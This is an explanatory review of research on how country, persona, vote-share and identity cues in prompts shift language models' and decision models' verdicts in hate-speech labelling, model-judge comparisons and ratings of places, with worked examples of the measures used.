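# How Location, Political Framing and Numbers Shift the Judgements of Language Models

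## How a language model judges a text and how a shift is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it to follow instructions, so a user can ask it to judge a text, for example by labelling a post hateful or harmless, rating the credibility of a claim, or picking the better of two answers. Online platforms can use these judgements to moderate posts. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, point out that manual review alone cannot cover the decisions a large platform has to make, and that older classifiers, which learn one fixed scheme of categories, may need new training data whenever the rules change. A language model can take the new rules as part of its input. AI developers also use language models to grade the output of other models.

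Anything in a model's input, called the prompt, can affect its verdict. Besides the text being judged, a prompt may contain the country where a post appeared, the political leaning of its author or the share of users who complained about it. A cue is a piece of such context whose effect on the verdict is being tested. The base prompt is the same request without the cue. Research on the subject compares the verdicts given with and without the cue, which is difficult because verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to it.

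### Instruction, text and allowed answers

A request for a verdict contains an instruction or question, the text, and some indication of which answers are acceptable. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) used about the shortest prompt possible, with the word "Statement", the post, and the question "Is the given statement hateful?" For four of their nine models, they added "Answer in one word only."

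A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and in this set-up nothing restricts it to the allowed answers, so researchers have to sort the replies afterwards. Masud and colleagues accepted yes or no, hate or non-hate, and hateful or non-hateful, recovered what they could by hand, and discarded the rest. Unusable replies were common in 2024. On roughly 11,000 posts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave 1,971 and a model called Zephyr gave 3,948. They have since become rare. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent some 15,000 requests to each of seven language models in October 2026 for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, and every model returned a usable verdict at least 98% of the time.

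Researchers choose how much to put into the instruction. Masud and colleagues gave no definition of hate speech and relied on what the models had learned in training, since earlier work had found that definitions do not reliably help. Newer evidence supports that finding. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave seven model configurations the definition from each of four hate-speech datasets. Agreement with the human labels rose significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons and fell significantly in 8. Mazzoni and Failla varied the prompt further by adding written rules, adding similar cases that moderators had already decided, and lengthening or shortening the list of rules from which the model could choose.

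A model judge is a language model that rates or compares texts. In much of the research on model judges, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge has to name the better one. Lukassen and colleagues took their instruction from CALM, a benchmark of biases in model judges. This instruction lists six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them. The judge must then give a short explanation followed by the letter A or B. Because the instruction forbids several of the influences under test, any that remain are stronger evidence of bias.

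### Decision models

Since September 2026, decision models have offered another way to get a verdict. A decision model reads text as a language model does, but doesn't generate any. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines it as a model that takes a state s (the material to judge), a question q and a set of options O, and returns a probability for every option in O from a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network). The option with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the model's confidence. For a post and the options "hateful" and "harmless", the output might be 0.83 and 0.17.

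The company TypeSafe AI started the trend for decision models with Jev, which its founder presented as a tool for software rather than for conversation. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, uses the name "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, effortless thinking. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision model" and describes the kinds of question that Jev accepts. A yes/no question returns the probability that a statement is true. A choice question returns a probability for each option on a list, and a score question returns a position on a scale whose levels the user describes in words. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, note that a decision model, unlike an ordinary classifier, has no fixed list of labels, because the caller supplies the options with each request.

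A decision model differs from a chat model mainly in how it produces the number. A chat model can also state a confidence, but it writes that figure as text, whereas a decision model computes it (*Our Own Jev*, 2026). The two are often closely related. Of the eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, five are fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of language models. One of these, Perplexity Decider, is the language model Qwen3.8-27B with a decision head in place of its text output. An interface called SemIf uses an ordinary Qwen model without retraining it and reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers. Jev may be the exception. TypeSafe states that Jev is not a language model but has not published its architecture.

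Decision models matter here because they are cheap enough that a platform could run one on every post. On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts that researchers wrote to test hate-speech detectors, Paschalides and colleagues found that Jev scored 1.6 macro-F1 points below the best commercial language model, GPT-6 Sol, at about 97% lower cost. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100, balances missed cases against false alarms, and gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight. Since decision models share an ancestry with language models, we would expect them to be susceptible to cues too, and Lukassen and colleagues found each of the eight biased in at least three of twelve tests.

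### The design of "Hate Personified"

Masud and colleagues presented their study in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It is a useful reference point because it tested country, persona and vote-share cues with one prompt format, in which the cue came first, then the post, then the question. The study used 86 prompts in English and 40 in other languages. All were zero-shot, meaning they contained no examples of labelled posts.

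| Cue | Example of the wording | Posts | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | "The following statement was made in Singapore" | CREHate: 1,580 in English | Labels by annotators from that country |
| Language | "The following statement was made in Hindi language" | MLMA (Arabic, French) and HASOC-2020 (German, Hindi): 500 per language | The dataset's own labels |
| Persona | "Suppose you are a person who follows Islam" | CREHate | The majority label |
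| Verdict of one person | "A female annotated the following statement as hateful" | CREHate; variants for the four other languages | The majority label; share of posts labelled hateful |
| Vote share | "The following statement was labeled hateful by 75% annotators" | HateXplain: 10,999 in English | The base prompt and the other vote shares |

CREHate is the most valuable of these datasets for this purpose because annotators from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore all labelled the same posts, so each country cue has a matching set of human answers. The personas have no such match. When a prompt tells the model to judge as a Muslim or as a person with a doctorate, the study can show that the labels shift and compare them with the majority label, but it cannot show whether they shift towards the answers those groups would give. The researchers invented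 the vote shares (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), which had no connection with any actual votes on the post.

Masud and colleagues began with eight open models and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI. For the main experiments they kept GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google with 11 billion parameters. Both agreed comparatively well with the human labels and almost never gave an unusable reply. FlanT5-XXL labelled all the English posts, but GPT-3.5 labelled only a random 500 per dataset because access was limited. Both models are very old by the standards of late 2026, so their responses to cues are evidence about models of their time.

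HateXplain sorts posts into hateful, offensive and normal. The study left out the offensive ones, and this probably made the labels look steadier than they would be on a live platform. Offensive posts are the hard cases, and GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of them hateful in the tests by Paschalides and colleagues. Cues also have most of their effect on close calls. For most of their tests, Lukassen and colleagues found that a cue flipped 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, against 3% of those above 0.9.

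### What a cue may describe

The same word can play different roles in a prompt. For example, "conservative" may describe the forum where a post appeared, making it a cue about the text's origin, like a country or language cue. It may describe the post's author, making it a source label. It may be part of an instruction to judge as a conservative would, making it part of a persona. It may describe the user, in which case it seems to have nothing to do with the post. Or it may describe people who found the post hateful, in which case the prompt contains other people's verdicts.

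Studies do not always keep these roles apart. Masud and colleagues classify two kinds of prompt as persona prompts. One is an instruction to imagine being a person of a given ethnicity, and the other is a report that a person of that ethnicity "annotated the following statement as hateful". The second kind gives the model an answer as well as an identity, and an answer is a strong hint whoever it comes from. Isolating the effect of the identity therefore requires comparing identities while keeping the reported answer the same.

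Adding any sentence at all can also disturb a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues appended notes such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" to a comparison of two answers. As a control, they used a note of the same form that mentioned a software engineer. The identity notes changed a median of 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and the software engineer note changed 4. Without the control, a reader might have attributed the identity notes' effect to race, religion or sexuality.

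### Warranted and unwarranted sensitivity

When a cue changes a model's verdict, the change is warranted only if the cue is relevant to the right answer.

Slurs give a clear example of a warranted shift. HateCheck's definition of hate speech exempts reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves. Under that definition, a statement that the author belongs to the group can change a post from hateful to harmless, so a model that never changed its verdict in response would be making a mistake. A shift would be unwarranted in one of the CALM tests, which adds a note after two answers that Assistant A loves eating pasta with homemade tomato sauce. The note is irrelevant on any view of what makes an answer good.

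Most cues of practical interest fall between the reclaimed slur and the pasta. Whether a country cue should affect the judgement depends on whether a platform means to apply the standard of the place where the post appeared or a single standard for everybody. A vote share is evidence only if real people voted, but the prompt reads the same if somebody made the number up. A model can also give far too much weight to a cue that deserves some. Calling a shift a bias therefore requires an argument about the right answer as well as a measurement of the shift.

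A judge can also err by keeping its verdict when a text changes. In one CALM test, a language model rewrites the better of two answers so that its reasoning becomes nonsense while its conclusion stays correct. The other answer is now better, so Lukassen and colleagues count the verdicts that do not change as errors.

### Measuring the shift

Suppose a model labels 100 posts twice, once with the base prompt and once with a cue.

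| | Cued prompt: hateful | Cued prompt: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt: hateful | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Base prompt: harmless | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that change. Here it is 5 + 15 = 20 posts, or 20%.

The hate-label share is the proportion of posts that the model labels hateful. It rises from 40% to 50%. Unlike the 20%, this figure shows the direction of the shift, but it measures only the net change, because the 5 posts no longer labelled hateful cancel out 5 of the 15 newly labelled hateful. If 10 posts had moved in each direction, the share would have stayed at 40% even though a fifth of the verdicts had changed.

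Cohen's kappa measures how often two sets of labels match, corrected for the matches expected by chance. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). The two prompts produce the same label for 80 of 100 posts, so p_o = 0.8. If the two sets of labels were independent, both labels would be "hateful" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the posts and "harmless" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so p_e = 0.5. Kappa is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

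Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the two prompts had agreed on 5 hateful posts and 75 harmless ones, with the same 20 changes, kappa would drop to 0.23. Partly for this reason, Masud and colleagues kept hateful and harmless posts in roughly equal numbers in most of their datasets. In the country and persona experiments, they used kappa to compare the model's labels with human labels, so a higher value after adding a cue is an improvement. With the base prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 0.58 on HateXplain and 0.52 on CREHate, while FlanT5-XXL reached 0.48 and 0.30. In the vote-share experiment, they used it to compare the model's own labels under different prompts, so a low value means only that the labels changed.

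None of these figures separates the cue's effect from chance. Many models give slightly different verdicts when given the same prompt twice, so part of the 20% might have changed without the cue. Sending the base prompt a second time shows how many verdicts change by chance. If 4% do, the excess change rate is 20 − 4 = 16 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues, who use this measure, point out that it can slightly understate an effect, because a random change sometimes undoes a change that the cue caused. They call an effect a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess lies above 5 points. With 100 posts, an excess of 16 points has an interval of very roughly 7 to 25 points, so the example would narrowly pass.

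The correction can reverse a ranking because some models change more of their verdicts than others when a prompt is simply repeated. Six of the eight decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one set of prompts, while the language models Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% on a plain repetition. The median decision model looked steadier than the median language model of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when measured by raw changes, but in only three when measured by the excess.

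Masud and colleagues made a weaker check for chance. They had FlanT5-XXL label each post 100 times while varying the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. On the base prompt, the share of posts labelled as hate averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. That variation is small next to a large shift, but it doesn't show how much the labels of individual posts changed, because those changes may cancel out in the overall share.

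Decision models allow a finer measurement because their probabilities can move without changing the verdict. Under four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried, including a claimed majority and an invented citation, the median decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts. The verdict flipped about as often. Even shifts that leave the verdict unchanged would directly affect a platform that removes posts above some threshold or sends uncertain ones to a human.

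### Why accuracy can stay the same

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct labels, is the figure most evaluations lead with, but it can miss a shift completely. In the example, 15 posts become hateful under the cue and 5 become harmless. Suppose human annotators consider 8 of the 15 hateful and 7 harmless, and 2 of the 5 harmless and 3 hateful. The cue has then corrected 8 + 2 = 10 verdicts and made 7 + 3 = 10 others wrong. Accuracy is unchanged, even though the model labels ten more posts hateful and the outcome is different for 20 authors.

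Something very similar happened when Paschalides and colleagues added a definition of hate speech to the prompt. On a test set of 4,120 posts, the smaller of their two SemIf models changed almost one verdict in five, but its macro-F1 moved by less than one point. The larger model changed 21% of its verdicts on the same posts, with 7% going from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong, and its macro-F1 fell by 7.2 points. The definition therefore changed nearly the same number of verdicts in both models, although only the larger model's score changed much. Paschalides and colleagues recommend that evaluations report changes in individual predictions even when the overall score is stable.

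## Country and language cues in hate-speech judgements

People in different countries often disagree about whether a post is hateful. Platforms often know where a post comes from, so they could easily add the country to a model's prompt to make its verdicts fit local opinion. Researchers who tried this have reached opposite conclusions. Masud and colleagues found that naming the country brings a model's judgements closer to those of local annotators, and they recommend doing so. Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026), in *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, found that country cues make models less accurate, and they trained models to resist them.

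### How far people in five countries disagree

The country experiment in "Hate Personified" uses posts from CREHate, a dataset that Lee, Jung and colleagues built to measure national differences (*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, 2023). They took 980 of its 1,580 English posts from an older collection that mostly reflects a North American view. They gathered the other 600 from Reddit and the YouTube channels of news sites, 150 each for Australia, the UK, Singapore and South Africa, using search terms that local people suggested. Five annotators from each of these countries and five from the US then labelled every post, and the majority view in each country became that country's label.

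The label was the same in all five countries for 56.2% of the posts. Some of the disagreements plainly depend on local knowledge. Most annotators in Australia, the UK and South Africa thought a comment with an Australian slur for Aboriginal people was hateful, but most in Singapore and the US did not. Most annotators in every country except Australia thought a comment with a British slur for Travellers was hateful. However, when Lee and colleagues examined 400 disputed posts, they most often traced the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive topics.

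Nationality accounts for less of the disagreement than the 56.2% suggests. On average, two countries' labels matched on 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK. When Lee and colleagues instead drew pairs of five-person panels at random from all 25 annotations of each post, the panels' labels matched on about 81%. This difference is too large to be chance, but most of the disagreement between two national panels would have arisen between any two panels of five people. Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, compared individual annotators in the same dataset and found that Singaporeans agreed with one another less often than with Americans. So even a model with perfect knowledge of national opinion could probably gain only a few percentage points from a country cue on these labels.

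### The country experiment in "Hate Personified"

When Masud and colleagues named the country before each post, FlanT5-XXL's agreement with local annotators rose by a statistically significant amount for all five countries. The effect sizes, normally measured in standard deviations for this kind of test, ranged from 0.71 for the UK to 1.50 for South Africa. GPT-3.5 did less well and, even with the cue, still agreed more with annotators in the US, the UK and Australia than with those in South Africa and Singapore.

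Masud and colleagues suggest that training methods explain the difference between the models. FlanT5-XXL was trained only to follow instructions, whereas GPT-3.5 was also trained on human feedback, which may have added its own bias. Their experiment can't test this, because the two models also differ in size and training data.

FlanT5-XXL's improvement may have little to do with the countries. Its kappa on CREHate was only 0.30 with the base prompt, which left plenty of room for a change in wording to help. In another experiment on the same posts, Masud and colleagues told the model for every post that a man had annotated it as hateful. This gave no information about which posts were hateful, but kappa with the majority label was still 0.42, and it was the same when the annotator was a woman or a non-binary person.

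A country cue is also the same for every post in a run. If FlanT5-XXL had used the cue as information about Singapore, naming Singapore should have improved its match with Singaporean labels more than with Australian ones. Masud and colleagues did not report that comparison.

### Language tags

For posts in languages other than English, Masud and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a tag, which is a sentence naming the post's language. They wrote the tag and the question once in English and once in the language of the post. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between GPT-3.5's judgements and the datasets' own labels.

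| Prompt | Arabic posts | French posts | German posts | Hindi posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no tag | 0.580 | 0.344 | 0.502 | 0.242 |
| English, tag | 0.660 | 0.425 | 0.537 | 0.371 |
| Local language, no tag | 0.140 | 0.272 | 0.412 | 0.018 |
| Local language, tag | 0.305 | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.031 |

The tag raised kappa in all eight comparisons, but the German gains are small enough to be due to chance, and Masud and colleagues ran significance tests only on FlanT5-XXL. It is odd that the tag helped, since GPT-3.5 could already identify the language from the post itself. Masud and colleagues conjecture that the tag steers the model towards what it has learned about that language. The experiment did not compare the tag with a neutral sentence, so the extra wording alone may again have been enough to raise kappa.

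The language of the prompt mattered more than the tag. GPT-3.5 did worse on all four sets of posts when the prompt was in the local language, partly because many of its replies were unusable. Without the tag, 222 out of 500 replies were unusable in Arabic and 131 in Hindi. Masud and colleagues reduce kappa in proportion to such replies. Without that reduction, the Arabic kappa rises from 0.14 to about 0.25, still less than half the kappa for the English prompt.

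Later models handle local-language prompts much better. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2025) contains 300 memes in five languages, labelled by native speakers in the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Switching the prompt from English to the local language changed the accuracy of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on the matching country's labels by −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points. None of these changes was significant.

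### Country cues in stronger models

Two studies gave country cues to stronger models than FlanT5-XXL and scored them against local labels. Neither found a benefit.

Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4, in its November 2023 version, whether each CREHate post was hate "in" a particular country, which set a local standard without specifying where the post appeared. Naming a country changed 6.5 to 8% of GPT-4's verdicts but didn't bring them closer to that country's labels. Accuracy on the named country's labels stayed at 79.7% for the UK and fell slightly for the other four, with the largest drop for Singapore, from 74.7% to 73.3%. Lee and colleagues also compared the verdicts under each country cue with every other country's labels. With Singapore named, GPT-4 still matched 79.7% of the British labels, well above its score on the Singaporean ones.

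Without a cue, GPT-4 matched American labels most often, at 80.6%, and Singaporean labels least often. The gap remained on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, with GPT-4 matching 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. This suggests that the gap isn't only due to Singaporean annotators agreeing with one another less.

Bui and colleagues tried the same approach with memes, giving the country's name to GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, an open model with 72 billion parameters. When the memes were in the country's main language, accuracy on that country's labels fell in nine of ten cases, by up to 2.8 points, and didn't change in the tenth (Qwen2-VL and India). No single drop was significant, but the results give no reason to expect an improvement.

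More detail about the annotator has not helped much either. Cai and Zafarani gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, up to eight facts about a CREHate annotator, including nationality and religion, and asked it to predict that person's label. Its F1 score fell from 55 to 48. GPT-5, released in 2025, predicted individual labels with 71% accuracy. Much smaller classifiers that Cai and Zafarani trained on the dataset with the same facts reached about 76%.

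*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) tested three open models from 2023 and 2024 on two other datasets. It measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher hate score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Adding annotators' demographic details to the prompt lowered AUC in five of six tests. Several models trained on labelled examples improved with the details, in one case by 7.5 points on a scale of 100, which suggests that the details contain some useful information that the prompted models did not use well.

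### Judging as someone from another country

Piot and colleagues were concerned with chatbots such as ChatGPT that can remember facts about a user, including the user's country, and add them to later prompts. To simulate this, the researchers told models to "Adopt the identity of someone from" a country and to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". This is a stronger intervention than adding a remembered fact, because it asks the model to take on an identity rather than only describing the user.

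Earlier research had found that models rate poorer places lower, and Piot and colleagues wanted to know whether similar prejudices affect hate-speech detection. Their test set contained 4,826 English posts from MetaHate, a collection that merges 36 datasets and gives each post one label. They drew twelve countries at random from the bottom 25 of a human rights index, the bottom 25 of an index of legal equality for LGBTQ+ people, and the countries where the law requires married women to obey their husbands. Six were in Asia (Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Afghanistan, China, North Korea and Brunei), two in Africa (Uganda and Nigeria) and two in Latin America (Cuba and Nicaragua), and the other two were Russia and Belarus. The researchers were not trying to match opinion in these countries.

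The five models were open, had between 3.8 and 27 billion parameters, and were released in 2024 and 2025. Each judged the posts with and without a persona, in English and translated into the official language of the persona's country. In the table, "missed hate" is the share of hateful posts that a model labelled harmless.

| Model | Macro-F1, no persona | Macro-F1, persona | Macro-F1, persona and translation | Missed hate, no persona | Missed hate, persona | Missed hate, persona and translation |
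|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 74.3 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 32.4% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 80.6 | 75.1 | 71.8 | 17.0% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 60.8 | 56.1 | 49.5 | 54.1% | 75.1% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 74.1 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 42.4% | 31.8% | 40.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 66.4 | 59.6 | 52.8 | 7.7% | 6.1% | 8.4% |

The persona lowered macro-F1 in all five models. Llama, Nemo and Gemma missed more hate. DeepSeek and Phi missed less, so their scores must have fallen because they labelled more harmless posts hateful. Translation without a persona had a smaller effect. Llama's rate of missed hate stayed at 32.2%, and DeepSeek had the largest drop in macro-F1, at 4.8 points.

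Llama's missed hate varied with the country, from 62% for Nigeria and Uganda to 79% for Russia, 80% for Cuba and 92% for North Korea. The North Korean figure is shaky, because the reported counts imply that Llama gave a usable answer on only about 560 of some 1,300 hateful posts. Piot and colleagues also tried personas from the countries where the posts' authors lived. Llama then missed 60% of hateful posts as an American and 54% as a Briton. (The text of the paper describes these two rates as around 80% of the rate without a persona, but its own table puts them well above it.)

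This comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of posts, and the British rate from only 50 hateful ones. But more than half of Llama's increase seems to occur even when the persona comes from a country with comparatively strong protections. Prejudice about particular countries can explain the differences between personas, but the effect of adopting any persona probably explains the rest.

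### Training the effect away

To make verdicts less dependent on the persona, Piot and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Nemo and Phi on 19,306 further posts. Training of this kind adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. They computed the ordinary loss for each post twice, once without the persona (L_plain) and once with it (L_country), and combined the two:

L = (1 + α) × (L_plain + L_country) / 2

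The penalty α is zero for most posts. It is positive if the model is right without the persona and wrong with it, or if it gives an unusable answer. Each ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If this probability is 0.9 without the persona and 0.3 with it, the two losses are 0.11 and 1.20, and their average is 0.65. An illustrative α of 1 doubles the loss to 1.31, so the post counts twice as much in training.

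The formula does not reward consistency alone. If the model is wrong both times, its answers agree and no penalty applies, but both errors still add to the ordinary loss. Both halves of the formula also push the model towards the dataset's label, so it learns to treat the same answer as correct in every country.

Training Llama with only four personas (Afghan, Bruneian, Qatari and Saudi) raised its macro-F1 with a persona from 62.7 to 71.7, or to 73.2 when the training posts were in the personas' languages. These gains recovered 78% and 91% of the original drop caused by adding a persona. Llama also got better without a persona, so the gap between its scores with and without one was still between 4 and 5 points, down from 11.6. Its judgements also improved for some countries that were not in the training, such as Nigeria and Uganda. The improvement was much smaller for Cuba, Nicaragua and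 Russia, where Llama still missed about two thirds of the hateful posts.

The other two models hardly benefited. After training in English, Nemo's macro-F1 with a persona went from 75.1 to 75.2, while its score without a persona rose by one point, so the gap widened slightly. Phi's score with a persona went from 59.6 to 59.9. Piot and colleagues point out that Nemo and Phi had lost less to begin with. They did not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same posts, so it is unclear how much of Llama's recovery came from the penalty.

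### Why the studies disagree

The same change in a model's verdict can count as an improvement or an error, depending on how a study scores it. Suppose a model labels the comment with the British slur for Travellers hateful, then switches to harmless when the prompt mentions Australia. Masud and colleagues would count this as a correction, because most Australian annotators considered the comment harmless. Piot and colleagues scored their models against a single label for everybody, so they would count the switch as missed hate.

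That single label is not always reliable. Piot and colleagues examined samples of 100 posts that their fine-tuned models had missed, and doubted the dataset's label in 74% of cases. In one such post, labelled hateful, the author says they hate racists.

The cue "Made in Singapore" describes the post and may help a model recognise a local insult, whereas an instruction to become a Saudi changes who is judging. The model then has to predict what that person would think, and given only a nationality, it may well fall back on a stereotype. Political personas raise the same difficulty. For countries at the bottom of rights rankings, an especially likely stereotype is a person who sees nothing wrong with contempt for women or gay people. Piot and colleagues had no labels from Saudi Arabia, so their results show that Llama moved away from the dataset's label but not whether it misjudged Saudi opinion.

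| Study | Role of the country | Models | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masud and colleagues | Where the post was made | FlanT5-XXL, GPT-3.5 | Labels from that country | Better for all five countries with FlanT5-XXL; uneven with GPT-3.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | Whose standard applies | GPT-4 | Labels from that country | No gain |
| Bui and colleagues | Country information added to the question | GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL | Labels from that country | No gain, mostly small losses |
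| Piot and colleagues | Who is judging | Five small open models | One label for everybody | Worse for all five |

These differences explain how the two studies could reach opposite conclusions, but they barely strengthen the case for country cues. Both Lee and colleagues and Bui and colleagues also used local labels, and they named the country without assigning an identity. The only evidence of a benefit comes from FlanT5-XXL, which was already a weak classifier, and from language tags on GPT-3.5. Adding a country's name seems unlikely to have brought the judgements of 2023 and 2024 models closer to local opinion, and telling a small model to adopt a nationality probably makes it less accurate. The models of late 2026 could behave differently. The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5, and Cai and Zafarani did not report how well it performed without the annotators' details.

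### What would settle the question

A decisive test would concentrate on posts that countries label differently, of which CREHate has 692. Every country gives the other posts the same label, so a cue has no local difference to capture. Each country would need many more than five annotators, because people within a country also disagree. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.57 between annotators in its samples from English-speaking countries, where they sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. Comparing two halves of the same country's annotators would show how well a model could reasonably be expected to do.

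The model should judge every post with each country named in the prompt, and researchers should score each set of verdicts against every country's labels, as Lee and colleagues did. If the cue works, agreement should improve most with the labels of the country in the prompt. Researchers should also vary the country's role, naming it as the place where the post was made, the source of the standard and the nationality of the judge. Otherwise a difference between two studies could again come from the wording.

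The test would also need two controls, a repeated base prompt and an irrelevant sentence of the same form as the cue. In their 2026 study, Cai and Zafarani shuffled the demographic details so that they no longer matched the person who had given the label. In the setting most favourable to such information, the real details raised a trained model's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while the shuffled ones gave 64.5. Shuffled country names would provide the same kind of control here.

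Accuracy and kappa would not be enough, because countries differ in how much they consider hateful. In Multi3Hate, American annotators labelled 51% of the memes hateful and Chinese annotators 63%. A model could therefore agree more with Chinese annotators just by labelling more memes hateful, even if it were no better at identifying the ones they object to. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks the posts, and it would be easy to calculate from a decision model's probabilities.

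The test would also have to include several models, because a country cue that helps one may not help another. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared eight open models on online comments from Singapore. The best, Phi-4, reached a kappa of 0.91 with human-checked labels, but agreement between models peaked at about 0.42.

Finally, the countries should include some with weak legal protections, and the annotators should come from those countries. Without their judgements, researchers cannot tell whether a lenient verdict from a model told to judge as a Saudi reflects what Saudis think or what the model has learned to associate with them.

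## Ratings of places and the effect of the user's location

The country cues in hate-speech prompts describe a post or the person judging it. A model can also judge a place itself, for instance when somebody asks where to live, and a chatbot service can add the user's location to the prompt. Ratings of places show which associations a place name brings into a judgement.

### Rating the residents of 2,000 places

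Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, gave five models descriptions of 2,000 inhabited places around the world. Each description contained coordinates, an address and a list of nearby places. The models had to rate each place from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to everywhere else that people live.

Six topics had a known answer, such as population density or average temperature. On these the models did well. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with actual temperatures and 0.83 with infant mortality. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the places in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated.)

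Five other topics were residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. Manvi and colleagues argue that an unbiased model would rate every place the same, rate places at random or refuse. Instead, all five models tended to give higher ratings to places where a higher share of infants survive, which the researchers used as a measure of living standards. For intelligence, the correlation ranged from 0.18 for Llama 2 to 0.67 for Gemini Pro. As a control, the researchers asked about things that hardly vary between places, such as residents' body temperature, and the models' ratings showed little agreement on which places scored high.

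Naming the state and country is enough to produce most of the effect. When Manvi and colleagues removed the coordinates from GPT-3.5's prompt, the correlation for attractiveness stayed at 0.50. It fell to 0.34 when they removed the address, and rose to 0.49 when they put back only the state and country.

GPT-3.5 showed the same preferences in a more ordinary request, when Manvi and colleagues asked it whether to visit Africa or Europe for various purposes. It chose Africa in all 30 replies about safaris, wildlife and deserts, and in none of the 50 about meeting people who were likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini to make 20.3 million comparisons between places in the spring of 2025 and concluded that its answers favour Western, white and affluent places. Both tests forced the model to choose, so a very slight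 preference could look like a strong one.

### The GeoDecisions benchmark

The pattern persists in much newer models. In *Seeing Is Locating* (November 2026), Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues gave the same 2,000 places and eleven topics to six decision models as part of the GeoDecisions benchmark. Four of the models are open, and the other two are Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

The options were the 100 ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. The researchers averaged these ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it. If a model put half its probability on 5.0 and half on 6.0, the place's score would be 5.5. The researchers gave each model every place in three forms: as coordinates, as a place name, and as the full description from 2024.

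On topics with known answers, the models rated places fairly accurately when given place names. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 with temperature and 0.69 to 0.87 with population density, night-time lights and the share of built-up land. When given only coordinates, five of the six models had correlations of 0.40 or less on the last three topics.

On the five topics about residents, every model gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, whichever form the description took.

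### How the bias score works

Wongso and colleagues measured this tendency with a score that they took from Manvi and colleagues:

B = ρ × MAD × α²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between a model's ratings and infant mortality. MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance of the ratings from their mean. The answer rate α is the share of places that the model agreed to rate. A negative score means that poorer places got lower ratings. (The 2024 study used infant survival instead, so its scores have the opposite sign.)

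Suppose a model rates the intelligence of residents in six places and refuses to answer for one of them.

| Place | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Rating | Distance from the mean of 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 20 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 45 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| E | 70 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| F | 30 | refused | – |

The ratings put the five places in almost the reverse order of their infant mortality. Only A and B are out of order, so ρ is −0.9. The distances add up to 4.0, so MAD is 4.0 / 5 = 0.8. The model rated five of the six places, so α² is 25/36, or about 0.69. The score is −0.9 × 0.8 × 0.69 = −0.50. If the model had rated F without changing ρ or MAD, the score would have been −0.72.

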